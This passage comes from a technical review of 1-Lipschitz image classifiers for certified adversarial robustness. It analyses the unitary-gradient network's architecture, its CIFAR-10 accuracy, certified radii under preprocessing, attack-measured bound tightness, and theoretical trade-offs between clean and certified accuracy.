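| 3 | 48 × 8 × 8 | 41,472 | 192 × 4 × 4 |
| 4 | 192 × 4 × 4 | 663,552 | 768 × 2 × 2 |
| 5 | 768 × 2 × 2 | 10,616,832 | 3,072 × 1 × 1 |

The image has 3,072 numbers at every stage. Two fully connected layers then reduce these to 1,024 and then 512, and the last layer produces the ten scores. The first block always uses the absolute value, because three channels can't be split into pairs for MaxMin or OPLU.

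The network has about 15 million weights, 71% of them in block 5. The first three blocks, which process the image while it still has some spatial detail, have about 44,000 in total. By the time the network has many channels, the image is too small for a convolution to do much. With wrapped edges, a 2 × 2 image allows only four different shifts, so some of the nine positions in a 3 × 3 kernel are redundant. Brau and colleagues also noticed this problem and called the last two blocks a strong limitation of the network on small images.

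### Two last layers for the same set of classifiers

Brau and colleagues give two ways to build the last layer. The simpler one, which they call bounded, takes a matrix Q with perpendicular rows of length 1 and divides it by √2. Each row then has a squared length of ½, and because the rows are perpendicular, the squared distance between any two is ½ + ½ = 1.

They worried that fixing the length of every row would make training harder when there are many classes, a problem that earlier work on orthogonal last layers had pointed out. Their second version, the unbounded layer, therefore fixes only the distances. It starts from a free matrix U and reduces

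Ψ(U) = Σ_{h<k} (‖U_h − U_k‖² − 1)²

with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates curvature from recent gradients. The sum runs over all pairs of classes and is zero exactly when every distance is 1. For ten classes, three steps bring the distances to within about 0.00001 of 1. The text describes the result as a differentiable function of U, like the formulas for orthogonal layers. The code in the appendix is simpler, and overwrites the stored matrix with the result each time.

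The unbounded layer looks more flexible, but it can't produce any classifier that the bounded layer can't. Ten points at distance 1 from one another are the corners of a regular simplex, the generalisation of the equilateral triangle, and all such simplices have the same shape. To check this, subtract the average of the C rows from each row and call the results c₁, …, c_C. They sum to zero and still lie at distance 1 from one another. Adding up the squared distances from c_i to all the others gives

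C − 1 = C‖c_i‖² + Σ_j ‖c_j‖².

The last sum is the same for every i, so all the c_i have the same length. Solving for that length gives ‖c_i‖² = (C − 1)/(2C), and the dot product of any two different c_i is −1/(2C). For ten classes, these values are 0.45 and −0.05.

Every unitary pair difference layer with C classes therefore has the same table of lengths and dot products once its rows are centred. Two sets of vectors with the same table differ only by a rotation or reflection R, so any unbounded layer has rows of the form

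W_i = R(Q_i/√2) + v,

with the same shift v for all classes. The rotated rows R·Q_i are again perpendicular and of length 1, so they belong to another bounded layer. The shift adds the same number v·z to every score, where z is the input to the last layer, and this number cancels in every score difference.

With three classes, for example, the bounded layer can have the rows (0.707, 0, 0), (0, 0.707, 0) and (0, 0, 0.707). For z = (1, 0.5, 0.2), the scores are 0.707, 0.354 and 0.141. Adding (5, 5, 5) to each row raises every score by 8.5. The rows are now much longer, but the margin and the certified radius are both still 0.354.

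The two versions could still differ in how easily they train, but the measured accuracies suggest that any such difference is small. Brau and colleagues report twelve comparisons between the two layers, across three activations, two kinds of preprocessing and four image sizes. The unbounded layer is ahead in ten, level in one and behind in one, with an average difference of 0.2 percentage points and a maximum of 0.5. Most of these differences are smaller than the spread between training runs. Their direction is fairly consistent, so L-BFGS may help training slightly, but the results provide no evidence that the longer rows themselves help.

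The bounded layer is an ordinary orthogonal last layer divided by √2, and this rescaling changes neither the radius nor the decision boundary. The unitary-gradient network is therefore close to its competitors, but differs in that its inner layers may not widen, which keeps every gradient at full length.

### Clean accuracy in the 2023 experiments

Brau and colleagues compared their network with three earlier 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. LargeConvNet uses BCOP convolutions, ResNet9 uses the Cayley transform and LipConvNet5 uses SOC. They trained every configuration four times from different random weights, both with raw pixel values and with "standard normalisation", which subtracts each colour channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

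All the networks were trained with a multi-margin loss, which adds a penalty for every wrong class whose score comes within m of the correct class's score. The unitary-gradient network used m = 0.5, and the others used m = 0.5·√2 ≈ 0.71. Because the others divide their margins by √2, both settings target a certified radius of 0.5, so this part of the comparison is fair. The training schedules were less uniform, since the unitary-gradient network trained for 300 epochs with the Adam optimiser, while each of the others followed the recipe from its own paper.

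The table gives mean accuracies for 32 × 32 images, with the best of six variants for the unitary-gradient network and the original activation for the others:

| Network | Normalised pixels | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|
| LargeConvNet | 79.0% | 72.2% |
| ResNet9 | 78.7% | 66.4% |
| LipConvNet5 | 78.0% | 68.8% |
| Unitary-gradient network | 72.7% | 70.6% |

On raw pixels the unitary-gradient network comes second in accuracy, 1.6 points behind LargeConvNet. On normalised pixels it is last by more than five points. The spread between runs was below one point everywhere, so chance doesn't explain a gap of that size. Nor does a lack of weights, since the large BCOP network in Brau's thesis has only 2 million. LipNeXt, from 2026, has since surpassed all of these figures, reaching 85.0% on the same dataset.

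The same experiments also tested whether the absolute value can replace the sorting activations, which take more computation. Brau and colleagues found no significant loss from the switch. On raw pixels, this fits LargeConvNet, which lost 0.4 points of accuracy, but not LipConvNet5, which lost 3.3 points, several times the spread between its runs. In the unitary-gradient network, the best version with the absolute value was 0.6 points less accurate than the best version overall on normalised pixels and 1.4 points less accurate on raw ones.

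The last blocks work poorly on tiny images, so the obvious remedy is to enlarge the input images first. At 256 × 256, block 5 works on 16 × 16 pixels instead of 2 × 2, and a max-pooling layer then shrinks the result so that the fully connected layers still fit. Accuracy on raw pixels rose to 72.8% at 64 × 64, 76.2% at 128 × 128 and 78.5% at 256 × 256. Brau and colleagues concluded that the enlarged network outperforms the others on raw pixels and comes close to them on normalised ones. But enlarging the images also has effects other than giving the convolutions more pixels to work on.

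### What a radius of 0.5 means in pixels

A certified radius is a distance in the network's input space. Preprocessing can stretch that space, so the same radius covers a smaller change to the original image.

Normalisation subtracts a mean from each pixel value, which doesn't affect distances, and then divides by a standard deviation s. A change of length 0.5 in normalised values is therefore a change of length 0.5·s in the original ones. Brau and colleagues don't state the values they used, but for CIFAR-10 images with pixels between 0 and 1, s is about 0.25 in each colour channel, so a radius of 0.5 becomes about 0.125. If the channels have slightly different deviations, the guaranteed radius is 0.5 times the smallest one.

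Enlarging the images also stretches distances. If each pixel becomes an 8 × 8 block of copies, one changed value becomes 64 changed values, and the length of the perturbation grows by a factor of √64 = 8. A radius of 0.5 at 256 × 256 therefore guarantees a radius of only 0.5/8 = 0.0625 for changes to the 32 × 32 image. A uniform brightness change of length 0.5 is 2.3 of the 255 brightness levels at 32 × 32, but only 0.3 at 256 × 256. Brau and colleagues don't say how they enlarged the images. Smooth interpolation would stretch fine patterns less than copying does, but uniform changes just as much.

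The next table applies both factors to the unitary-gradient network, taking s as 0.25 and the better of the available variants at each size:

| Image size and pixels | Factor on distances | Radius of 0.5 in original pixels | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32, raw | 1 | 0.5 | 70.6% |
| 64 × 64, raw | 2 | 0.25 | 72.8% |
| 32 × 32, normalised | 4 | 0.125 | 72.7% |
| 128 × 128, raw | 4 | 0.125 | 76.2% |
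| 64 × 64, normalised | 8 | 0.063 | 72.6% |
| 256 × 256, raw | 8 | 0.063 | 78.5% |
| 128 × 128, normalised | 16 | 0.031 | 74.9% |
| 256 × 256, normalised | 32 | 0.016 | 76.8% |

A larger factor makes the task easier because the scores can change faster per unit of change in the original image, and because the training loss, which always targets a radius of 0.5, requires less robustness. Brau and colleagues say normalisation helps because the layers can't learn to rescale a channel. The arithmetic suggests, more simply, that normalisation loosens the Lipschitz constraint on the original pixels by a factor of about 4.

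The three competitors gained 6.8 to 12.3 points from normalisation, so the constraint must have been limiting their accuracy on raw pixels. The variants of the unitary-gradient network gained only 1.4 to 3.2 points at 32 × 32, so something else was limiting their accuracy, probably the cramped last blocks. The two rows with a factor of 4 support this. They have the same effective constraint, so looser scaling can't explain why accuracy is 3.5 points higher at 128 × 128 than at 32 × 32.

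Those rows also allow a fairer comparison with the other networks, whose normalised inputs have a similar factor of about 4. At this factor, the unitary-gradient network reaches 76.2% and the others reach 78.0% to 79.0%, so larger images close more than half of the gap but not all of it. With raw 256 × 256 images, the unitary-gradient network reaches 78.5% at a factor of 8, still slightly below the 79.0% that LargeConvNet reaches with half that factor. Comparing this 78.5% with the 72.2% for raw 32 × 32 images means comparing networks whose constraints differ eightfold.

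Brau and colleagues enlarge the images only for their own network, arguing that ordinary designs, which can have as many early channels as they like, gain nothing from it. This is plausible with regard to room for the convolutions, but they overlook the scaling. The competing networks' gains from normalisation show that scaling helps those networks a lot.

Looser constraints don't always help. At 128 × 128 and 256 × 256, the unitary-gradient network did 1.3 and 1.7 points worse with normalisation than without it. Perhaps the training loss then requires such a small radius (0.016 in original pixels in the most extreme case) that it no longer discourages boundaries close to the images.

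Enlarging the image also weakens the unitary-gradient property. The gradient of a score difference has length 1 with respect to the 256 × 256 input. The slope with respect to an original pixel is the sum of the slopes for its 64 copies, which can add up or cancel, so the gradient with respect to the original image can have any length from 0 to 8. The certificate must use the maximum of 8, so the bound can be loose for an attacker who changes the image before the system enlarges it.

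### Certified accuracy

Brau and colleagues' strongest claim is about certified robust accuracy. They plot it for radii from 0 to 0.5 and find the unitary-gradient network ahead of all three competitors at every radius. For this plot they used the version of the network that takes raw 256 × 256 images. The competitors accept only 32 × 32 images, so a first step shrinks the enlarged images back to that size by nearest interpolation, which keeps only one pixel from each 8 × 8 block.

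As they point out, this step is 1-Lipschitz, so the competitors' certificates remain valid. But it is a poor choice for a robustness test, because an attacker can shift a pixel of the small image by changing a single pixel of the large one. If the step averaged each block instead, the smallest perturbation that shifts an average by a given amount would change all 64 pixels by that amount, making it eight times as long. Averaging has a Lipschitz constant of 1/8, so every certified radius of the competitors would grow by a factor of eight. If the enlarged images consist of copied pixels, the competitors' predictions on the test images would stay the same.

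A competitor that certifies a radius of 0.2 on a 32 × 32 image certifies 0.2 on the enlarged image if the shrinking step uses nearest interpolation, and 1.6 if it uses averaging. The plot ends at a radius of 0.5 on enlarged images. With averaging, this would correspond to 0.0625 on the originals, where the competitors still certify many more images. The published lead therefore depends on the choice of shrinking step, and the paper doesn't give the numbers needed to redraw the plot.

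The tests with 32 × 32 inputs avoid this problem because all the networks receive the same pixels. Brau and colleagues report in the appendix that, in these tests, the unitary-gradient network has the same relative drop in accuracy as the others when the radius grows. If every network keeps the same share of its clean accuracy at a given radius, they rank as they do without an attack. That would put the unitary-gradient network slightly behind LargeConvNet on raw pixels and clearly behind all three on normalised pixels.

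The gap can be estimated from published figures. Brau lists the large BCOP network with 72.1% clean accuracy and 58.2% certified robust accuracy at ε = 36/255, so 81% of its correct predictions are certified. The same share of 70.6% would be about 57%, though this figure is extrapolated from the reported pattern rather than measured.

In the thesis, Brau no longer claims an advantage and writes that the network's certified accuracy "does not outperform" that of other 1-Lipschitz models. He links this to its low clean accuracy and believes that the strict constraints on the architecture limit what it can learn. The claim of higher certified accuracy at every radius thus holds for the one setup with enlarged images, and there is no good reason to extend it to the architecture in general.

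The unitary-gradient network's bound is designed to be nearly exact, but it doesn't certify more images because the training loss pushed all the networks towards the same certified radius of 0.5. To certify that radius for an image, a network with a loose bound has to place its decision boundary well beyond 0.5 from the image, while a network with an exact bound can place it at 0.5, so both can certify the same number of images.

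## Attack experiments on how close the certified radius comes to the true minimum

The design of the unitary-gradient network should make its bound nearly exact, and attacks can test whether it does. For each input, the tightness ratio is the certified radius divided by the size of the smallest perturbation that a strong attack can find. A ratio of 1 means the bound is exact.

No attack can find a perturbation smaller than the true minimum, so the measured ratio can understate the tightness of the bound but not overstate it. In the five-input example from the first section, input 1 has a certified radius of 0.9, a true distance of 1.1 and an attack distance of 1.2, so the true ratio is 0.82 and the measured one is 0.75. On input 4, the attack misses a much closer point, and the measured ratio is 0.17 when the true one is 0.5. A high ratio is therefore strong evidence that the bound is tight,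 because the true distance lies between the proven radius and the distance to an actual misclassified input. A low ratio can mean either that the bound is loose or that the attack is weak.

These comparisons assume that the attack's final input is classified differently from the original. In one set of measurements, Brau and colleagues found that the distances for fewer than 20 images were too small, which they attribute to the attack not having converged. A ratio above 1 contradicts the certificate theorem, so it always indicates an error in the attack or in the certification code.

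### The two attacks

Brau and colleagues used one attack for perturbations that may push pixel values outside their valid range and another for perturbations that may not. The first, the iterative penalty method, minimises

‖δ‖ + c · max(0, m(x + δ)),

where m is the score of the original class minus the highest rival score. The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second penalises it for not yet having changed the class. The method works as follows:

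1. Set the weight c to the middle of the range from 0 to 100.
2. Adjust δ by gradient descent for up to 10,000 steps. Stop when m lies between −0.00005 and 0, which means that the input has only just crossed the decision boundary.
3. Halve the range for c and repeat, 12 times in all.

The linear classifier with a score of 5 and a slope of 5 shows the effect of c. For a perturbation of length s in the best direction, the objective is s + c(5 − 5s) until the perturbation reaches the boundary at s = 1. With c = 0.1, the objective is 0.5 + 0.5s, which is smallest with no perturbation. With c = 1, it is 5 − 4s, which keeps falling until s = 1, the exact distance to the boundary. Any c above 0.2 gives this distance here, but a network with a slope of 1 needs a c above 1.

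As published, the method raises c after a run that converges and lowers it after a run that doesn't. But if a run fails to reach the boundary because c is too small, c must increase instead, so this step is worth checking when reimplementing the method.

The second attack, Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN), which Rony and co-workers published in 2019, needs no weight c:

1. Draw a sphere of some starting radius around the input.
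2. Take gradient steps that increase the network's training loss, and move the result back onto the sphere.
3. If the class has changed, shrink the sphere. If it hasn't, enlarge the sphere. Then repeat from step 2.

The gradient determines only the direction of the perturbation, and success or failure determines its length.

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, compared these attacks on an ordinary 32-layer residual network. The averages below cover 5,424 CIFAR-10 test images, all correctly classified and within about 0.5 of the boundary:

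| Attack | Average distance found | Forward and backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.346 | 3 per class |
| DDN | 0.338 | 1,000 |
| Iterative penalty | 0.289 | 50,609 |
| Shortest of the three for each image | 0.283 | – |

On average, DDN's perturbations were 19% longer than the shortest known ones, and the penalty method's were 2% longer. Even the last row gives only an upper bound on the true average.

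### The 2023 measurements

Brau and colleagues measured the tightness ratio on CIFAR-10 for the unitary-gradient network and the three earlier 1-Lipschitz networks. Their main table covers normalised inputs without pixel limits and raw inputs with them, so both normalisation and pixel limits change between the two settings. The appendix adds the other two combinations. Each cell below gives the mean ratio, with the number of test images in brackets. Cells for the unitary-gradient network give the range over the tested variants.

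| Network | Normalised, no limits | Raw, no limits | Normalised, with limits | Raw, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet9 | 0.26 (7,904) | 0.44 (6,663) | 0.21 (7,900) | 0.34 (6,669) |
| LargeConvNet | 0.44 (7,933) | 0.58 (2,429) | 0.36 (2,148) | 0.46 (7,219) |
| LipConvNet5 | 0.52 (7,840) | 0.74 (6,912) | 0.41 (7,838) | 0.58 (6,911) |
| Unitary-gradient | 0.96 (7,215–7,327) | 0.93–0.95 (6,755–7,127) | 0.67–0.69 (4,386–7,311) | 0.70–0.71 (6,940–7,125) |

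The counts include only images that the network classified correctly and on which the attack converged. The test set has 10,000 images, and ResNet9 classifies about 79% of them correctly after normalisation, so a count of 7,904 means that the attack converged on nearly all the correctly classified images. LargeConvNet is the main exception, because two of its four ratios are based on about a third or less of its correct predictions. Brau and colleagues don't explain why. If the missing images were hard to attack, those two ratios could be too high. However, LargeConvNet ranks third in all four columns, so the order of the networks doesn't depend on those two ratios.

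The ratio of 0.96 means that the smallest perturbation found was typically about 4% longer than the certified radius. The ratio had a small spread across images, about 0.05. For comparison, the median radius and DeepFool distance that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured on an ordinary convolutional network give a ratio of about 0.01.

A weak attack is unlikely to explain the competing networks' low ratios. The bound on ResNet9 with normalised inputs would be exact only if the penalty method returned perturbations nearly four times as long as the true minimum. The same method came within 4% of the certified radius on the unitary-gradient network, and within 2% of the best known distances on an ordinary network. It may well do somewhat worse on ResNet9, but a nearly fourfold error is implausible.

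### How the rivals lose slope

Along the perturbation that the attack found, the margin M drops to zero over a length D, so its average slope is M/D. For the three rivals, the certified radius is M/√2, which allows for a slope of up to √2 ≈ 1.41. The ratio of the certified radius to D is therefore the average slope divided by √2. ResNet9's ratio of 0.26 means that its margin fell with an average slope of only about 0.26 × 1.41 ≈ 0.37. The corresponding slopes are 0.62 for LargeConvNet and 0.74 for LipConvNet5.

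Brau and colleagues state the conditions under which layers preserve the full slope, but they don't trace each rival's ratio to particular layers. Some causes follow from the designs. The rivals' layers may widen the representation, which can shorten gradients. ResNet9 also has skip connections, which can shorten gradients if they average their two branches.

The last layer also matters, because the slope can reach √2 only if the weight rows of the two leading classes are √2 apart. If the last layer is only required to have a spectral norm of at most 1, its rows can be much closer together. For example, two perpendicular rows of length 0.5 are only 0.71 apart, which halves the ratio even if all the earlier layers are perfect.

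None of these losses can occur in the unitary-gradient network, but its gradient can still change direction at a kink, after which a straight path no longer follows it exactly. If the gradient were always 16° off the path, the ratio would be cos 16° ≈ 0.96. The attack may also account for part of the 4% gap.

Normalisation considerably lowers the ratios of the competing networks, for example from 0.74 to 0.52 for LipConvNet5, but hardly affects that of the unitary-gradient network. Rescaling a fixed network's inputs by a single factor would multiply the radius and the distance equally and leave the ratio unchanged, so the difference must come from training. A likely explanation is that a certified radius of 0.5 is harder to reach on raw pixels than on normalised ones, so training on raw pixels pushes the slopes closer to their limit.

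### Why pixel limits lengthen the distance

Pixel limits can only lengthen the smallest perturbation, and they usually do. The certified radius stays the same, so the ratio drops.

Suppose an image has two pixels, (0.5, 0.1), and its score is 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 0.08. The score equals 0.3 and its gradient has length 1, so the certified radius of 0.3 is exact if pixels can take any value. The smallest perturbation is then (−0.18, −0.24), which lowers the second pixel to −0.14. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the second pixel can fall by only 0.1, which lowers the score by 0.08. To lower the score by the remaining 0.22, the first pixel must fall by 0.22/0.6 ≈ 0.37. This perturbation has length 0.38, so the ratio of the certified radius to the true minimum is 0.3/0.38 ≈ 0.79. The ratio is below 1 because the bound was designed for the problem without pixel limits.

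For all four networks, the ratios on raw inputs are 21% to 26% lower with pixel limits than without. The limits may not explain the whole drop, because Brau and colleagues also switched from the penalty method to DDN. On the ordinary network, DDN's average distance was 17% longer than the penalty method's. If the same were true of the unitary-gradient network, the switch alone would lower a ratio of 0.95 to about 0.81, more than half of the way to 0.70. This probably overestimates the effect of the switch, because an ordinary network is likely to have a more irregular boundary.

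The ratios without limits measure how well the network approximates a signed distance classifier. The ratios with limits are more relevant for a system that receives only valid images. With limits, the unitary-gradient network's certified radius is about 70% of the distance to the nearest adversarial image found.

### A tight bound can still be small

A ratio of certified radius to attack distance close to 1 doesn't mean the radius is large, because both distances can be small. The pixel-summing classifier of Fawzi and colleagues, for example, has a ratio of exactly 1 but a tiny radius.

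Suppose two networks both certify a radius of 0.5 for an image, but the smallest perturbation found has a length of about 0.52 for the first (a ratio of 0.96) and 1.92 for the second (a ratio of 0.26). The image counts equally towards both networks' certified robust accuracy at 0.5, but the second network, which has the looser bound, appears almost four times as robust on this image.

When a system uses the certified radius to decide which predictions to reject, a tighter bound leads to fewer wrong rejections. If the system rejects every prediction with a certified radius below 0.5, a ratio of 0.96 means it wrongly rejects only inputs whose distance is between 0.5 and 0.52. With a ratio of 0.26, it wrongly rejects inputs at distances up to 1.92.

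These ratios are for designs published up to 2023. Later networks such as LipNeXt use different layers and last-layer designs, so their ratios could be higher or lower.

### Distance estimates for ordinary networks

Ordinary networks have no useful global Lipschitz bound, but close to a smooth boundary the gradient already points roughly along the shortest route to it. In their work on the minimal perturbation, Brau and colleagues use this to estimate the distance. For each rival class they compute the gradient of the score difference once, follow it in a straight line towards the boundary, and locate the tie by bisection. The shortest of these lengths, t(x), is an upper bound on the true distance d(x), as with any attack. They also prove a lower bound. For any ρ between √2 and 2, all inputs close enough to the boundary satisfy

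t(x)/ρ ≤ d(x) ≤ t(x).

The proof uses two facts about smooth boundaries. When x is near the boundary, the gradient at x is almost parallel to the gradient at the nearest boundary point p, and around p the boundary lies between two parallel planes. The straight line from x reaches the far plane within a distance of ρ·d(x). The score there has the opposite sign from the score at x, so the line must have crossed the boundary.

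How close is close enough depends on

K = (smallest gradient length) / (largest norm of the second derivative),

taken over a region around the boundary. In his thesis, Brau proves that the bounds hold for all inputs within

σ = K · min((1 − ρ/2)/2, ρ² − 2)

of the boundary. This distance is largest for ρ ≈ 1.461, where it is about 0.13K. A linear classifier has no second derivative, so K is infinite.

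As an example, take the score x₂ − x₁², whose boundary is a parabola, and the input (1, 2). The line along the gradient meets the parabola after t = 0.392, and the true distance is 0.390. Dividing t by 1.461 gives a valid lower bound of 0.268. But the gradient has a length of at least 1 and the second derivative has norm 2, so K is 0.5 and σ is only 0.067. The bound is correct at this input, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it there. (The theorem also requires a bounded boundary, so one would have to close off the parabola far from the input.)

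When σ is known, one can certify a radius ε < σ by checking that t(x) > ρε, without knowing whether the input is near the boundary. If the input is within σ of the boundary, the theorem gives d(x) ≥ t(x)/ρ > ε. If it is farther away, d(x) ≥ σ > ε.

Finding σ is difficult. The theorem requires continuous second derivatives, which ReLU networks lack at their kinks. Brau argues that one can treat such a network as an approximation of a smooth function, but a smooth function that closely follows a kink has a very large second derivative there, which makes K and σ tiny. In the experiments, Brau and colleagues therefore estimated σ from data as the smallest distance at which t(x) was more than ρ times the shortest perturbation that any of three attacks had found.

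With ρ = 1.461, the estimated σ was 0.59 for handwritten digits, 0.58 for traffic signs, 0.13 for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 for images of clothing. For 0.12% to 0.54% of the test images within these distances, the supposed lower bound was larger than a known adversarial perturbation. On CIFAR-10, this happened for one image out of 852. Each failure is a counterexample, so the estimated σ does not prove the bound.

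CLEVER, a method that estimates a local Lipschitz constant from sampled gradients, failed on 32% to 67% of the same images. The comparison puts CLEVER at a disadvantage, because Brau and colleagues limited it to 20 evaluations per class, while the recommended number is 512,000.

Where the theorem holds, the lower bound is at least 1/1.461, or 68%, of the true distance, which is tighter than the competing methods' certificates on normalised inputs. However, the 852 CIFAR-10 images are only about 9% of the network's correct predictions, and each estimate takes one gradient and about 17 forward passes per rival class.

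Brau and colleagues suggest designing more regular networks to make σ larger, and mention networks with bounded gradients as a promising start. A unitary-gradient network would fix the numerator of K at 1, but its activation functions still have kinks, so the second derivative would remain unbounded.

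## What theory says about the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy

The 1-Lipschitz networks described so far classify CIFAR-10 images less accurately than ordinary networks do. The Lipschitz constraint alone can't explain this. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that any network with a finite Lipschitz constant can be made 1-Lipschitz by dividing its outputs by that constant, which leaves its predictions unchanged.

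Rescaling the scores doesn't change the certified radii. A trade-off exists only if no classifier can have both high accuracy and large certified radii.

### Separated classes

For two classes that lie a positive distance apart, Béthune and colleagues prove that some 1-Lipschitz function classifies every input correctly and has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. For a finite set of examples, a simple 1-Lipschitz function that makes no errors is

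f(x) = ½ (distance to the nearest negative example − distance to the nearest positive example).

A step of length s changes each distance by at most s, so f is 1-Lipschitz. If differently labelled examples are at least D apart, then at every example f has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least D/2.

Take four inputs on a line, with neighbours 0.4 apart and alternating labels. The formula above gives the "accurate score" in this table, and the "straight score" is x − 0.6:

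| Input | Label | Share of the data | Accurate score | Straight score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | − | 30% | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.4 | + | 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | − | 20% | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | + | 30% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The accurate score classifies all four inputs correctly and certifies a radius of 0.2 for each. Up to that radius, robustness costs no accuracy.

If a classifier correctly labels two inputs from different classes that are 0.4 apart, their certified radii add up to at most 0.4, because otherwise some point between them would have to belong to both classes. At least one of the radii is therefore 0.2 or less, and one input can have a radius of 0.3 only if the other has at most 0.1.

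Any classifier with 100% clean accuracy therefore has zero certified robust accuracy at a radius of 0.5, since every input has a differently labelled neighbour 0.4 away. To certify the input at 0 to that radius, a classifier must misclassify the input at 0.4. The straight score does this and certifies a radius of 0.6 for the two outer inputs, so its clean accuracy and its certified robust accuracy at 0.5 are both 60%.

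Béthune and colleagues cite evidence that the classes in most image datasets, including CIFAR-10, are separated. That evidence covers only collected images, so it doesn't show how close unseen images of different classes can be.

### Overlapping classes

If the same input can have either label, every classifier makes some errors. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and input x has label 1 with probability x. The most accurate classifier predicts 1 above 0.5 and is wrong 25% of the time. An attacker who can move inputs by up to r can change its prediction for every input within r of 0.5, which raises the error to 0.25 + r + r². For r = 0.05, this is about 30%. A classifier that ignores its input is wrong half the time, but no attack affects it, so it has the lower error under attack once r exceeds about 0.21.

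Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) analyse this trade-off for classifiers in general in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*. A classifier's error under attack exceeds the lowest possible error without attack by between 50% and 100% of the sum of its excess error without attack and the share of inputs whose prediction an attacker can change. In the example with r = 0.05, the excess error is zero and the share is 0.1, so the difference must lie between 0.05 and 0.1, and its actual value is 0.0525.

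The theorem implies that a robust classifier may have to ignore real detail. Suppose an interval of length 0.01 has positive labels 60% of the time, while the inputs around it are mostly negative. Predicting "negative" there too adds only 0.01 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.002 to the error. Predicting "positive" creates two boundaries, and with r = 0.05 an attacker can change the prediction for 11% of all inputs, which adds at least 0.055. With r = 0.0001, only 0.04% of inputs are exposed, so predicting "positive" is better.

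Zhang, Peng and Yang then ask how small any method can keep the excess error under attack, in the worst case over a family of distributions. They assume that:

- the inputs fill a d-dimensional unit cube, with a density that is bounded and nowhere close to zero
- the probability η(x) of label 1 varies smoothly, with an exponent β_j for the smoothness along coordinate j
- the share of inputs for which η is within t of ½ is at most a multiple of t^α
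- α is not too large relative to the smoothness.

Up to constant factors, the smallest achievable excess error with n training examples is

n^(−b(1+α)/(2b+d)) + ψ(r),

where b is the harmonic mean of the β_j. If β is the smallest of them, ψ(r) is r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) when αβ < 1 and r when αβ > 1, with a logarithmic factor in some cases where αβ = 1. Extra data shrinks the first term but not ψ(r), which remains even when the method knows the distribution exactly. For β = 1 and α = ½, ψ(r) is r^0.75, so halving the attack radius lowers this cost by about 40%.

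For β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1, they also derive the best excess error under attack for a given allowance of excess error without attack. With β = 1, α = ½, r = 0.01, unlimited data and the unknown constants set to 1, an allowance of 0.1 percentage points gives an excess error under attack of 10 points, an allowance of 0.8 gives 5, and an allowance of 3.2 gives 3.2. Larger allowances don't reduce it further. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, the excess error under attack also stayed flat at first, then fell, then levelled off as the allowance grew.

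The conflict between the two goals can be mild. In their one-dimensional example with r = n^(−1/2), a method that keeps the best rate without attack has a larger excess error under attack than necessary, by a factor of order n^(1/24). For a million examples, this factor is about 1.8, ignoring constants.

These lower limits also apply to certified accuracy, since a valid certificate never exceeds the true distance. They don't contradict the result for separated classes, where no inputs lie near the boundary. Photographs fit the new assumptions poorly because they occupy a tiny part of the space of all pixel arrays, so the rates don't estimate the size of the trade-off on CIFAR-10.

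### What constrained networks can represent

A good classifier may exist that no network of a given design can represent. A plain ReLU network with a limit on each layer's norm cannot represent even the absolute value, as the earlier example showed. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) notes that a computable limit on the product of the norms restricts a network more than a limit on its true Lipschitz constant would. It also describes a 2023 approximation bound by Jiao, Wang and Yang that does not improve as a ReLU network grows if the limit on its norm stays fixed.

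Sorting activations avoid this problem. In *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018), Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved their approximation theorem for GroupSort networks on closed and bounded sets of inputs. They derived it from a restricted version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result about approximating continuous functions. The restricted version requires a set of 1-Lipschitz functions that contains the maximum and minimum of any two of its members. For any inputs x and y and any two values that differ by at most ‖x − y‖, the set must also contain a function that takes those values at x and y.

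The proof builds an approximation to a 1-Lipschitz target f with error below ε:

1. For each pair x, y, choose a member of the set that equals f at both points.
2. Keep x fixed. Each chosen function stays below f + ε near its own y. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the whole input set, and the minimum of the corresponding functions is below f + ε everywhere. It still equals f at x.
3. This minimum stays above f − ε near x. Repeat the construction for finitely many points x whose neighbourhoods cover the input set, and take the maximum of the results. It is within ε of f everywhere.

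Linear functions with a slope of at most 1 provide the functions for step 1, and MaxMin units compute the maxima and minima.

The signed distance to the unit circle, ‖x‖ − 1, is the maximum of u·x − 1 over all unit directions u. Inside the circle, eight evenly spaced directions approximate it with an error of at most 0.076, and 32 directions reduce this to 0.005. The number of directions needed grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so the theorem alone gives no practical limit on the size of the network. Tanielian and Biau give upper bounds on depth and size for piecewise linear functions in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020).

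Taking the maximum of two networks requires running them side by side, and the Lipschitz constant of the combined map depends on the norm used for its output. The map from x to (x, −x) has Lipschitz constant √2 if the output is measured by its Euclidean norm, but 1 if it is measured by its largest absolute coordinate. Anil, Lucas and Grosse therefore use the largest absolute coordinate for the inner layers, so the absolute values in each row of a later weight matrix may sum to at most 1. Orthogonal matrices usually violate this limit. In the Cayley example, the absolute values in each of the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) sum to 1.4.

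In 2018, it was an open question whether GroupSort networks with a Euclidean limit on their weights could also approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output, though Anil, Lucas and Grosse had found no counterexample in experiments. Béthune and colleagues prove their theorems for networks with the largest-coordinate limit but use orthogonal matrices in their experiments, so their guarantee of zero error doesn't directly cover the networks they trained.

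Residual networks offer another route. Murari and co-workers based their 2025 approximation theorem for 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU on the same restricted theorem. A small case shows why ReLU is sufficient here. With w = (1, −1)/√2, the residual layer

h(x) = x − 2w·ReLU(w·x)

maps (3, 1) to (1, 3) and leaves (1, 3) unchanged. It sorts the pair, so it provides the same maxima and minima as a MaxMin unit.

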